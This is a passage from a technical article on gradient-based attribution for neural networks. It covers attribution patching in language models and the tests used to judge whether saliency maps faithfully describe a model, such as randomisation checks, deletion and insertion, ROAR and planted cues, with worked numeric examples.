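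Layer normalisation causes a different problem. It subtracts the mean of the entries in a token's vector and divides by their standard deviation, so scaling the vector up or down doesn't change the output. The slope in the direction of the vector is therefore zero, and gradient times input sums to zero over the vector's entries.

For example, normalising the token (3, 0, −3) gives (1.22, 0, −1.22). If the score is the first of these numbers, gradient times input is (0.20, 0, −0.20), which sums to 0 rather than 1.22. Treating the standard deviation as a constant in the backward pass gives (0.82, 0, 0.41), which sums to 1.22.

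*XAI for Transformers* (2022) proposes this change and also treats the attention weights as constants, so the backward signal passes only through the values. This avoids the vanishing softmax gradient, but a word that matters only because it directs attention to another word gets no attribution.

AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to keep this information. It also propagates relevance through the softmax and through the product that produces the attention scores (*Playing the network backward*, 2026). At each product, AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the two factors.

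An example from Edin and colleagues shows why halving helps. If both factors depend on the same input x, their product might be 4x × 5x = 20x². At x = 3 the product is 180, but gradient times input gives 120 × 3 = 360, which halving corrects to 180.

However, AttnLRP does not solve self-repair. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that its softmax rule equals gradient times input. In the three-position example, the values would keep their half of the relevance, but the attention scores would still get almost none.

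Edin and colleagues' own method, GIM, combines constant normalisation and halving with a flatter softmax in the backward pass. The flatter softmax would turn the weights 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 into about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09, at least doubling the gradients of the first two attention scores. GIM is designed to estimate the effect of changing several attention scores together, so it deliberately departs from the network's true sensitivity to each one.

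### Attribution to words

Language models use the same kind of blocks, but their tokens are words or parts of words, and the score is usually the logit of the next token. The model represents each input token as a vector called an embedding. Multiplying the embedding by its gradient, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives one number per token. Words can't change by infinitesimal amounts, so these numbers are useful only if the gradient also predicts the effect of removing or replacing a whole word.

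Edin and colleagues tested this on seven language models and six datasets. The table gives their comprehensiveness scores for Llama-3.1-8B on four of the datasets. A higher score means that removing the top-ranked tokens weakens the model's prediction more.

| Method | Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | Fact checking (FEVER) | Film reviews | Tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient times input | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
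| Integrated gradients | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| AttnLRP | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| GIM | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

AttnLRP and GIM clearly did better than the older methods and about as well as each other. The flatter softmax, GIM's correction for self-repair, contributed little, even though self-repair may be common. On the yes/no questions with the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, GIM scored 0.69 with the flatter softmax and 0.68 without it. The score fell much further without either of the two changes that other researchers had already proposed, to 0.36 without constant normalisation and 0.45 without halving.

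### Attribution patching

Researchers also use gradients to find which internal parts of a language model produce a behavior. The direct method is activation patching, in which they run the model on a prompt such as "City: Barcelona, Country:" and replace one component's activation with its value from a prompt about Beijing. If the score for "Spain" falls, that component mattered.

Each replacement needs its own run, and there can be billions of components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

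estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂S/∂a,

where a is the original activation and a′ is its replacement. This is gradient times input applied inside the network, with the other prompt as the baseline. Unlike a heatmap, each estimate has a correct answer that researchers can measure.

Kramár and colleagues found that many of the effects it missed came from keys and queries, the vectors that determine the attention scores. When one key changes, its attention weight follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. If the first of two positions has an attention score 6 higher than the second, its weight is 0.998 and the slope there is only 0.0025. If a replacement lowers the difference to 0, the weight falls by 0.498, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.015.

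In the other direction, from a difference of 0 to 6, the gradient predicts a rise of 1.5, although the weight can't exceed 1. The S-curve is neither convex nor concave, so the estimate can be too small or too large depending on the starting point.

To fix this, they recompute the softmax exactly with the new key or query and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all keys and queries together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

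Cancellation can also hide a component. If its direct effect on the score is 10 and its effect through later layers is −9, the total is 1. Overestimating the second effect by 10% gives −9.9 and reduces the total to 0.1. Kramár and colleagues therefore block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In Pythia-12B, this recovered three neurons with large effects that attribution patching had missed. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total, as cancellation would predict. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects can't explain why it was missed.

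Despite these failures, attribution patching was the most efficient of the methods compared for finding important components. Its false positives do little harm because researchers can check the highest-ranked components with activation patching, but missed components are more serious because they are ranked too low to be checked.

### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. They also tested a correction that adds the curvature of the score:

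corrected effect = δ · ∇S + ½ δᵀHδ,

where δ = a′ − a and H is the Hessian with respect to the activation. The last column splits the replacement into five smaller steps and corrects each one.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B, comparing numbers | 7.4 | 0.6 | not tested |
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
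| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, recalling facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

For Pythia-410M on names, the replacement was so large that the one-step correction overshot and more than doubled the error. On factual recall, neither version helped much. Curvature at the starting point is of little use when the score is saturated, because a flat region has almost no slope or curvature. In the S-curve example, the correction changes the predicted fall from 0.015 to 0.059, still far from the actual fall of 0.498.

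Saturation at the starting point explains at most part of the error on factual recall. By completeness, averaging the gradient over enough points between the two activations gives the exact effect of replacing one component. Yet integrated gradients with ten points had an error of 40.6% for Gemma-2-2B, compared with 51.7% for attribution patching. Either the gradient changes very sharply between the two activations, or the estimate differs from the measured effect for some other reason.

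Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the rest of the network, not from the nonlinearity at the component itself. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Zhang and Wang tested whole heads and neurons rather than keys and queries, which feed directly into a softmax. This may explain why their result seems to conflict with the problem that Kramár and colleagues found at the softmax.

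Zhang and Wang also tested GIM, which gave significantly worse estimates than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. In Edin and colleagues' own test, GIM was better than attribution patching at finding sets of connections that together reproduce a behavior. The results are compatible because GIM estimates the effect of changing several things at once, while Zhang and Wang measured the effect of replacing one component.

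Measuring some of the errors also helps correct the others. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that many errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They measure a small sample of components exactly, take the median error, and add it to the estimates for the rest. On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates.

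A component's error also tends to recur across prompts for the same task. By learning these errors from earlier prompts, they reduced the error in components' average effects on factual recall by 75% to 79%. The curvature correction had helped least on this task, although they tested different models and measured error differently.

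## Tests of whether a map describes the model

Researchers can check an attribution-patching estimate by replacing the activation and measuring the effect. A heatmap doesn't predict a single measurable number, so they have to test it indirectly. They randomise the network to see whether the map changes, remove pixels to see whether the prediction changes, or train a network on images in which they control the relevant cue.

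### Randomising the weights or the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). For one, the parameter randomisation test, they randomised the weights in steps from the last layer to the first and made a new map after each step. They also ran a version in which they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained. They used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomised in 17 steps, and small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

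"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" introduced the data randomisation test, which compares a network trained on the true labels with one trained on shuffled labels, where a picture of a 3 might have the label 7. The second network is trained until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and it does no better than chance on new images. If a method gives the same maps for both networks, the maps can't show anything about how images relate to labels.

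The researchers compared maps by eye and with four measures. Two were rank correlations, one using the maps' signed values and one using their absolute values. The third was SSIM, which compares the average, variation and pattern of two images patch by patch. The fourth compared the directions of edges.

| Method | Random weights | Random labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
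| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more fragmented |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Signs change, but the object's outline remains | Signs change, but the object's outline remains |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Map changes, but still marks most of the digit |

Guided Grad-CAM maps also hardly changed when the model's weights were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass the test, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. But Grad-CAM's pass depends on how similarity is measured. By SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 changed about as little as those of the two methods that failed.

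The outline in a gradient-times-input map comes from the input. Suppose five pixels of a digit image have the values (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). If one network's gradients are (0.3, −0.8, 0.5, −0.6, 0.9), the products are (0, 0, 0, −0.6, 0.9). If another network's gradients are (−0.7, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, −0.5), the products are (0, 0, 0, 0.8, −0.5). The nonzero products have opposite signs in the two networks, but a map of absolute values highlights the same two pixels. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that multiplying by the input makes maps similar whatever the network's weights, and that conclusions from images do not carry over directly to text.

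Even without this multiplication, the saliency map of an untrained convolutional network can show recognisable outlines. Suppose a row of pixels has the values 2, 2, 2, 6, 6, 6, and an arbitrary filter gives the left pixel of each neighbouring pair a weight of −3 and the right one a weight of 2. The weighted sum is negative for two equal pixels, so the ReLU outputs zero. It is positive only at the step from 2 to 6 (−6 + 12 = 6). If the score is the sum of all the ReLU outputs, its gradient is (0, 0, −3, 2, 0, 0), which marks the edge. Adebayo and colleagues use the same kind of network to explain why some saliency maps look so much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained model.

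### When a correct map should stay the same

The randomisation tests assume that a faithful map must change when the weights do. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that whether it must change depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit, and their similar maps could both be correct.

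In one experiment, the bottom half was deleted from half of a set of digit images, and a network was trained to tell whether an image was intact. For intact digits, this network's guided backpropagation maps looked clearly different from those of a network with random weights. So training can change guided backpropagation maps, at least on a task where it changes which part of the image matters.

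According to Binder and colleagues, a map might also stay the same because randomising a layer may leave much of the network's behavior intact. In ResNet-34, the skip connections carry signals past the randomised weights, and the class scores before and after randomisation were still clearly correlated. A faithful map of such a network should keep part of its old pattern.

Strong signals also tend to remain dominant when the weights are random. Suppose a neuron with random weights receives equal numbers of strong and weak inputs, and the strong ones are ten times as large. A theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that, when the strong inputs together raise the neuron's value, the weak inputs contribute at least as much in only about 3% of cases.

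These objections don't explain every failure. Sixt and colleagues showed that some backward rules converge to nearly the same pattern whatever signal enters at the top of the network, which is a defect of the rules themselves.

### Why noise gets good scores

A method can also pass for the wrong reason. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two patches, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, two identical patches give 1, while two unrelated patches give 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. A program that ignored the network and returned fresh random noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect result. Binder and colleagues argue that this favours gradient maps, whose values in deep networks resemble noise. They recommend using the test only to establish whether randomisation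 has any effect on a map, and never to rank the methods that pass.

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to repair the randomisation test. Their Smooth version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, and randomises the network from the first layer upwards. The averaging made gradient maps from before and after randomisation more similar, so gradient methods lost part of their advantage. The largest gap in SSIM between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

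Their Efficient version doesn't compare maps pixel by pixel. It sorts a map's values into bins and calculates the entropy

ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. Entropy is low when most pixels have similar values and high when the values are spread out. The score is the relative increase in entropy after all the weights have become random. For example, if seven of eight pixels fall in one bin and the eighth in another, the entropy is 0.38. If randomising the network spreads the pixels evenly over four bins, it rises to 1.39, and the score is about 2.7.

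Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad by this measure, the opposite of the original conclusion. No method was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset, and in some of them LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad scored slightly below random maps. The maps from every tested method changed to some degree, so all the methods passed the yes-or-no version of the test.

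An entropy-based score also fails to detect some changes, because entropy doesn't depend on where the bright pixels are. If randomisation moved every bright pixel from the dog to the background, the score would be zero.

Hedström and colleagues also rated the reliability of the tests themselves on a scale from 0 to 1. A reliable test should give stable results under slight noise and different results under disruptive noise. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the Efficient version scored between 0.55 and 0.74. The Efficient version scored higher in 12 of 16 comparisons, often by very little.

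Passing a randomisation test is at best a necessary condition for a map to describe the model. If a map stays the same when the network changes, it can't describe what the network learned, unless the change didn't affect the features the network uses. A map can also pass the test and still be wrong. The plain gradient passes easily, for example, but it can be zero for the features that produced a saturated score.

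### Deletion and insertion

Removal tests keep the trained network and change the image. The deletion test from earlier sections removes pixels from the image in the order given by the map, and the insertion test restores them to an empty image in the same order. The score is the area under the curve of class probability at each step, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

The two tests can favour different rankings even when the model is simple. Take the score

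S = min(x₁ + x₂, 1) + 0.6·x₃

at the input (1, 1, 1), with zero standing for a removed feature. Either of the first two features is enough for the first term. The table gives the area under the curve of S for three rankings, with the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1:

| Ranking | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1.13 | 1.13 |
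| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The best ranking for insertion is the worst for deletion. Restoring x₁ first immediately adds 1 to the score, but removing it first changes nothing because x₂ alone keeps the score up. A similar effect may explain why, in the brain tumour study by Akter and colleagues, a new network's maps did better on restoring pixels and worse on removing them.

Some newer methods rank regions by running these tests. A greedy search tries every remaining region at each step, so an image divided into 64 regions takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 runs of the network. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, report that such searches score best on insertion and deletion, as expected of methods that optimise these scores directly. Greedy search can still miss good combinations of regions. In one example, starting from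 a better set raised the insertion area from 0.772 to 0.889.

A larger problem is that a photograph with missing pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may fail even if those pixels carried no useful information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% when they replaced 90% of the pixels, chosen at random, with the average colour. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there.

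### How to remove part of a breast scan

The method of removal can also change which map scores best. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared seven saliency methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They used 1,022 samples, 116 of them for testing. They removed patches by making them far darker or far brighter than anything in the scans, by setting them to the scan's lowest intensity, or by attention masking, which excludes a patch from the transformer's computations.

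In this selection of deletion results, lower scores are better. Gradient attention rollout combines attention weights across layers and uses gradients to make the resulting map specific to a class.

| Method | Very dark | Lowest intensity | Very bright | Attention masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
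| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With very dark patches, all the methods did about as well as a random ranking, and HiResCAM did nominally worse. HiResCAM clearly beat the random ranking when the test used attention masking instead. A hospital that ran only the dark-patch test might have concluded that none of the maps contained any information about the model.

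Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout scored best with every kind of removal, so the choice of removal method didn't change the whole ranking. Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled option because it introduces no unnatural intensities. But the transformer still has to classify a scan with patches missing, which may also differ from what it learned to do.

Averaging Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, instead of using the map for one class, worsened its deletion result from 0.336 to 0.475, only slightly better than random. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage over methods that ignore the class may therefore come from being given the class to explain.

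### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) because images with pixels removed can look unlike those the network was trained on. For each method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test image by estimated importance and replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. They then trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. Lower accuracy in these networks means the method ranked the pixels better.

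They first checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, using a ranking that put those 4 last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even while only useless features were being removed. With retraining, it didn't fall until all 12 useless features were gone.

The large experiment covered ImageNet and sets of bird and food photographs, with five networks for each setting. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking on every dataset and at every level of removal. They were no better than an edge detector. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not beat the random ranking either.

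Ranking pixels by the signed gradient may explain part of this poor result. It puts a pixel with a gradient of −5 below one with a gradient of 0, although the score is far more sensitive to the first pixel. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values before ranking, the three methods did slightly better than random.

Two other methods did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradient of each noisy copy before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients across the copies. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why the methods worked so well but noticed that both tended to remove whole objects.

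Both methods can do this without describing the model correctly. In the earlier zigzag example, the score is x₁ plus a tiny zigzag in x₂, so only x₁ can change it noticeably. The gradient is always 1 for x₁, and is 5 or −5 equally often for x₂. With many noisy copies, SmoothGrad-Squared gives x₁ a value of 1 and x₂ a value of 25. VarGrad gives them 0 and 25, so x₁, the only feature that matters, disappears from the map. Ordinary SmoothGrad correctly gives them 1 and about 0.

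### What ROAR rewards

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, suggest that ROAR favours maps that remove large connected areas. They tested this on bird photographs with two random rankings that contain no information about any network. One removed scattered pixels and the other removed a single rectangle of the same total area. The table shows the accuracy after retraining, and ROAR treats lower values as better:

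| Share removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

When a test removes the pixels that a map ranks highest, the network can often infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but it can't reconstruct a whole missing object, such as a bird. A random ranking can therefore score very well if its top-ranked pixels happen to form one connected region.

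Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of existing methods. Blurring uses only the finished map, so it can't add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Replacing each value with the largest one nearby improved it in 74. ROAD, a revised test designed to reduce other biases in ROAR, had the same weakness: blurring improved the result in 78 comparisons, and using the largest nearby value improved it in 76. The smoothness of the unprocessed maps alone accounted for between 82% and 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods.

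This fits an earlier result on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that removing up to 70% of the pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation did not lower accuracy after retraining, while Grad-CAM did well on the same test. The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM's smooth maps gave it an advantage over their own method. When they smoothed their maps too, the two methods had similar results.

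ROAR, like DiffROAR, is also the wrong test of whether a map describes one particular network. Suppose the label always equals x₁, and x₂ is an unrelated coin flip. If a badly trained model relies on x₂, a faithful map marks x₂. ROAR then removes x₂ and trains a new network, which learns the label from x₁ and reaches 100% accuracy, the worst possible result for the map. A map that marks x₁ for every model would get a better result, because it would lower accuracy to 50%. Song and colleagues prove more generally that a map with no information about the model can get a better ROAR result than a map that has some.

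Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one the map describes. They argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original network. That seems reasonable if the network is well trained, but steady accuracy doesn't show that the removed pixels were uninformative. The retrained network can stay accurate by using other pixels that carry the same information, even if the original never used them.

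### Planted cues

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by designing the task so that they know which part of the image a successful network must use. Ross and colleagues did this with grey squares beside handwritten digits, and Shah and colleagues with BlockMNIST.

Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each of a set of digit images. They trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the added shape, each to 99% accuracy. The two networks saw the same images, so any difference between their maps should come from what each had learned. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

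A harder task used pairs of small photographs placed side by side, one from a group of five relevant classes and one from a group of five irrelevant ones. The label was the class of the relevant photograph, so an espresso beside a baboon was labeled "espresso". A network trained on these pairs was about 77% accurate, and its maps marked the espresso. The maps of a random network and of a network trained only on ordinary ImageNet pictures marked both photographs.

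These results show that guided backpropagation can reflect training when training teaches the network to ignore an object. They rest on a small number of example maps, which Yona and Greenfeld judged by eye. They also don't test class sensitivity. The photograph was irrelevant to all five classes, so a method that marks everything the network responds to would pass.

A more basic limitation of planted cues is that the tester knows about the grey square and checks whether it is bright on the map, while an engineer looking for an unknown shortcut has to recognise it from the map alone. Recognising a shortcut is easiest when it is a separate object, like the source tag on the horse photographs.

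It can be impossible to detect a shortcut from a saliency map when the shortcut has no location. Suppose a classifier's "horse" score is the average brightness of the photograph. Its gradient is the same at every pixel, so the gradient heatmap is even. Gradient times input returns a dimmed copy of the photograph, as does integrated gradients with a black baseline. If a white horse stands in a dark field, that copy will show the horse, and an engineer who doesn't already suspect brightness will probably conclude that the classifier recognises horses. The gradient map correctly shows the model's sensitivity to each pixel, and gradient times input correctly shows each pixel's contribution to the score. Gradient times input would get a perfect score on a planted-cue test that checked only whether the horse was bright in the map.

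To find such a shortcut, the engineer would have to change the brightness and see whether the score changes. The map doesn't help with this, because the engineer would have to think of testing brightness without it.

### Disagreement with a radiologist

In medicine, the most natural check is to compare the map's bright region with the area a radiologist would outline. This tests whether the map is clinically plausible. If the two regions differ, either the map describes the model wrongly or the model uses different evidence from the radiologist, and the comparison can't show which.

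The breast MRI classifier was correct on only 57% of the test scans and recognised 53% of the malignant cases. When the model missed a tumour, a map that leaves the tumour dark may describe the model accurately, but someone who scored maps by how well they covered tumours would count it as an error.

Agreement between methods is also ambiguous evidence that their maps describe the model. In the malignant scan that Poolpol and colleagues show, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion. But across the test set, removing the patches each method ranked highest affected the model's confidence to very different degrees. In scans without a lesion, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout produced noticeably different maps but similar removal results.

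A more informative test is to remove the lesion from the scan, as realistically as possible, and see whether the prediction changes. If the map marks the lesion but removing the lesion has no effect, the map is probably wrong about its contribution, unless other parts of the scan carry the same evidence. If the map doesn't mark the lesion and removing it has no effect, the map is consistent with the model's behavior, and the hospital has learned that the model isn't using the lesion. Comparing the map with the radiologist's outline would give the opposite verdict in both cases.

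### The same accuracy, a different map

A hospital might also retrain its model and find that the maps have changed although the accuracy has not. This can happen because the training loss is non-convex in the weights, as a network with one hidden unit shows:

S = v·ReLU(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂) + c.

Suppose the training data contain only the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the correct scores are 1 and 2. Network P has v = 1, u = (1, 0) and c = 0, so it computes x₁. Network Q has v = −1, u = (0, 1) and c = 3, so it computes 3 − x₂. Both fit the data perfectly. A third network has weights halfway between theirs.

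| Network | Score at (1, 2) | Score at (2, 1) | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 1 | 2 | (1, 0) |
| Q | 1 | 2 | (0, −1) |
| Halfway | 1.5 | 1.5 | (0, 0) |

The halfway network gives both inputs the same score. If the loss were convex, it would fit the data perfectly, as P and Q do. Whether training arrives at P or Q can depend on the random starting weights, such as whether v starts positive or negative. The map for P marks only x₁ and the map for Q marks only x₂, and both are correct.

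A linear model could also fit these two examples in many ways, because x₁ and x₂ always change together. But any mixture of its solutions would fit them equally well, and a small penalty on large weights would select the one that uses both features equally. The same penalty doesn't distinguish P from Q, because their weights have the same sizes.

A change in the map after retraining doesn't always reflect a real difference between models. In the zigzag example, shifting the zigzag slightly to one side can change the gradient from (1, 5) to (1, −5) while changing the score by at most 0.01. If retraining had this effect, the two networks would have different gradient maps even though they behaved almost identically.

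Changing the inputs can separate these cases. Raising x₂ by 1 while x₁ stays the same lowers Q's score by 1 and leaves P's unchanged, so P and Q use different features. The two zigzag networks would respond almost identically to any such change. Comparing accuracies can't separate the cases. Hooker and colleagues found that accuracy varied very little between runs when they retrained networks on the same altered images, but this doesn't show that the networks relied on the same pixels.

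The first case may be more troubling for a doctor. If two equally accurate models base the same diagnosis on different parts of a scan, neither map can be treated as a description of the disease, even if each map accurately describes its own model.

### Contradictory rankings

Guided backpropagation shows how much a method's results depend on the test. It failed the original randomisation test and did worse than random in ROAR, but it ranked above the gradient in the Efficient randomisation test and when Binder and colleagues blurred parts of the image. The blurring result is compatible with the failure in the original randomisation test, because strongly active features often matter to the prediction and stay active when only the upper layers are random.

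Recent comparisons of newer methods also disagree. *SVD-Fusion CAM* reports a better deletion result for HiResCAM than for Grad-CAM on ordinary photographs, but the study of breast scans reports a clearly worse one. The first study used convolutional feature maps and the second used a transformer, and Nishankar and colleagues found that rankings transfer only weakly between these two kinds of network.

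*SVD-Fusion CAM* also reports that PCG-CAM's maps changed more after randomisation than those of Grad-CAM, HiResCAM or the paper's own method, but gave the worst insertion and deletion results of the four. The two tests used different images, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but a large change after randomisation doesn't guarantee that a map finds the pixels a network needs.
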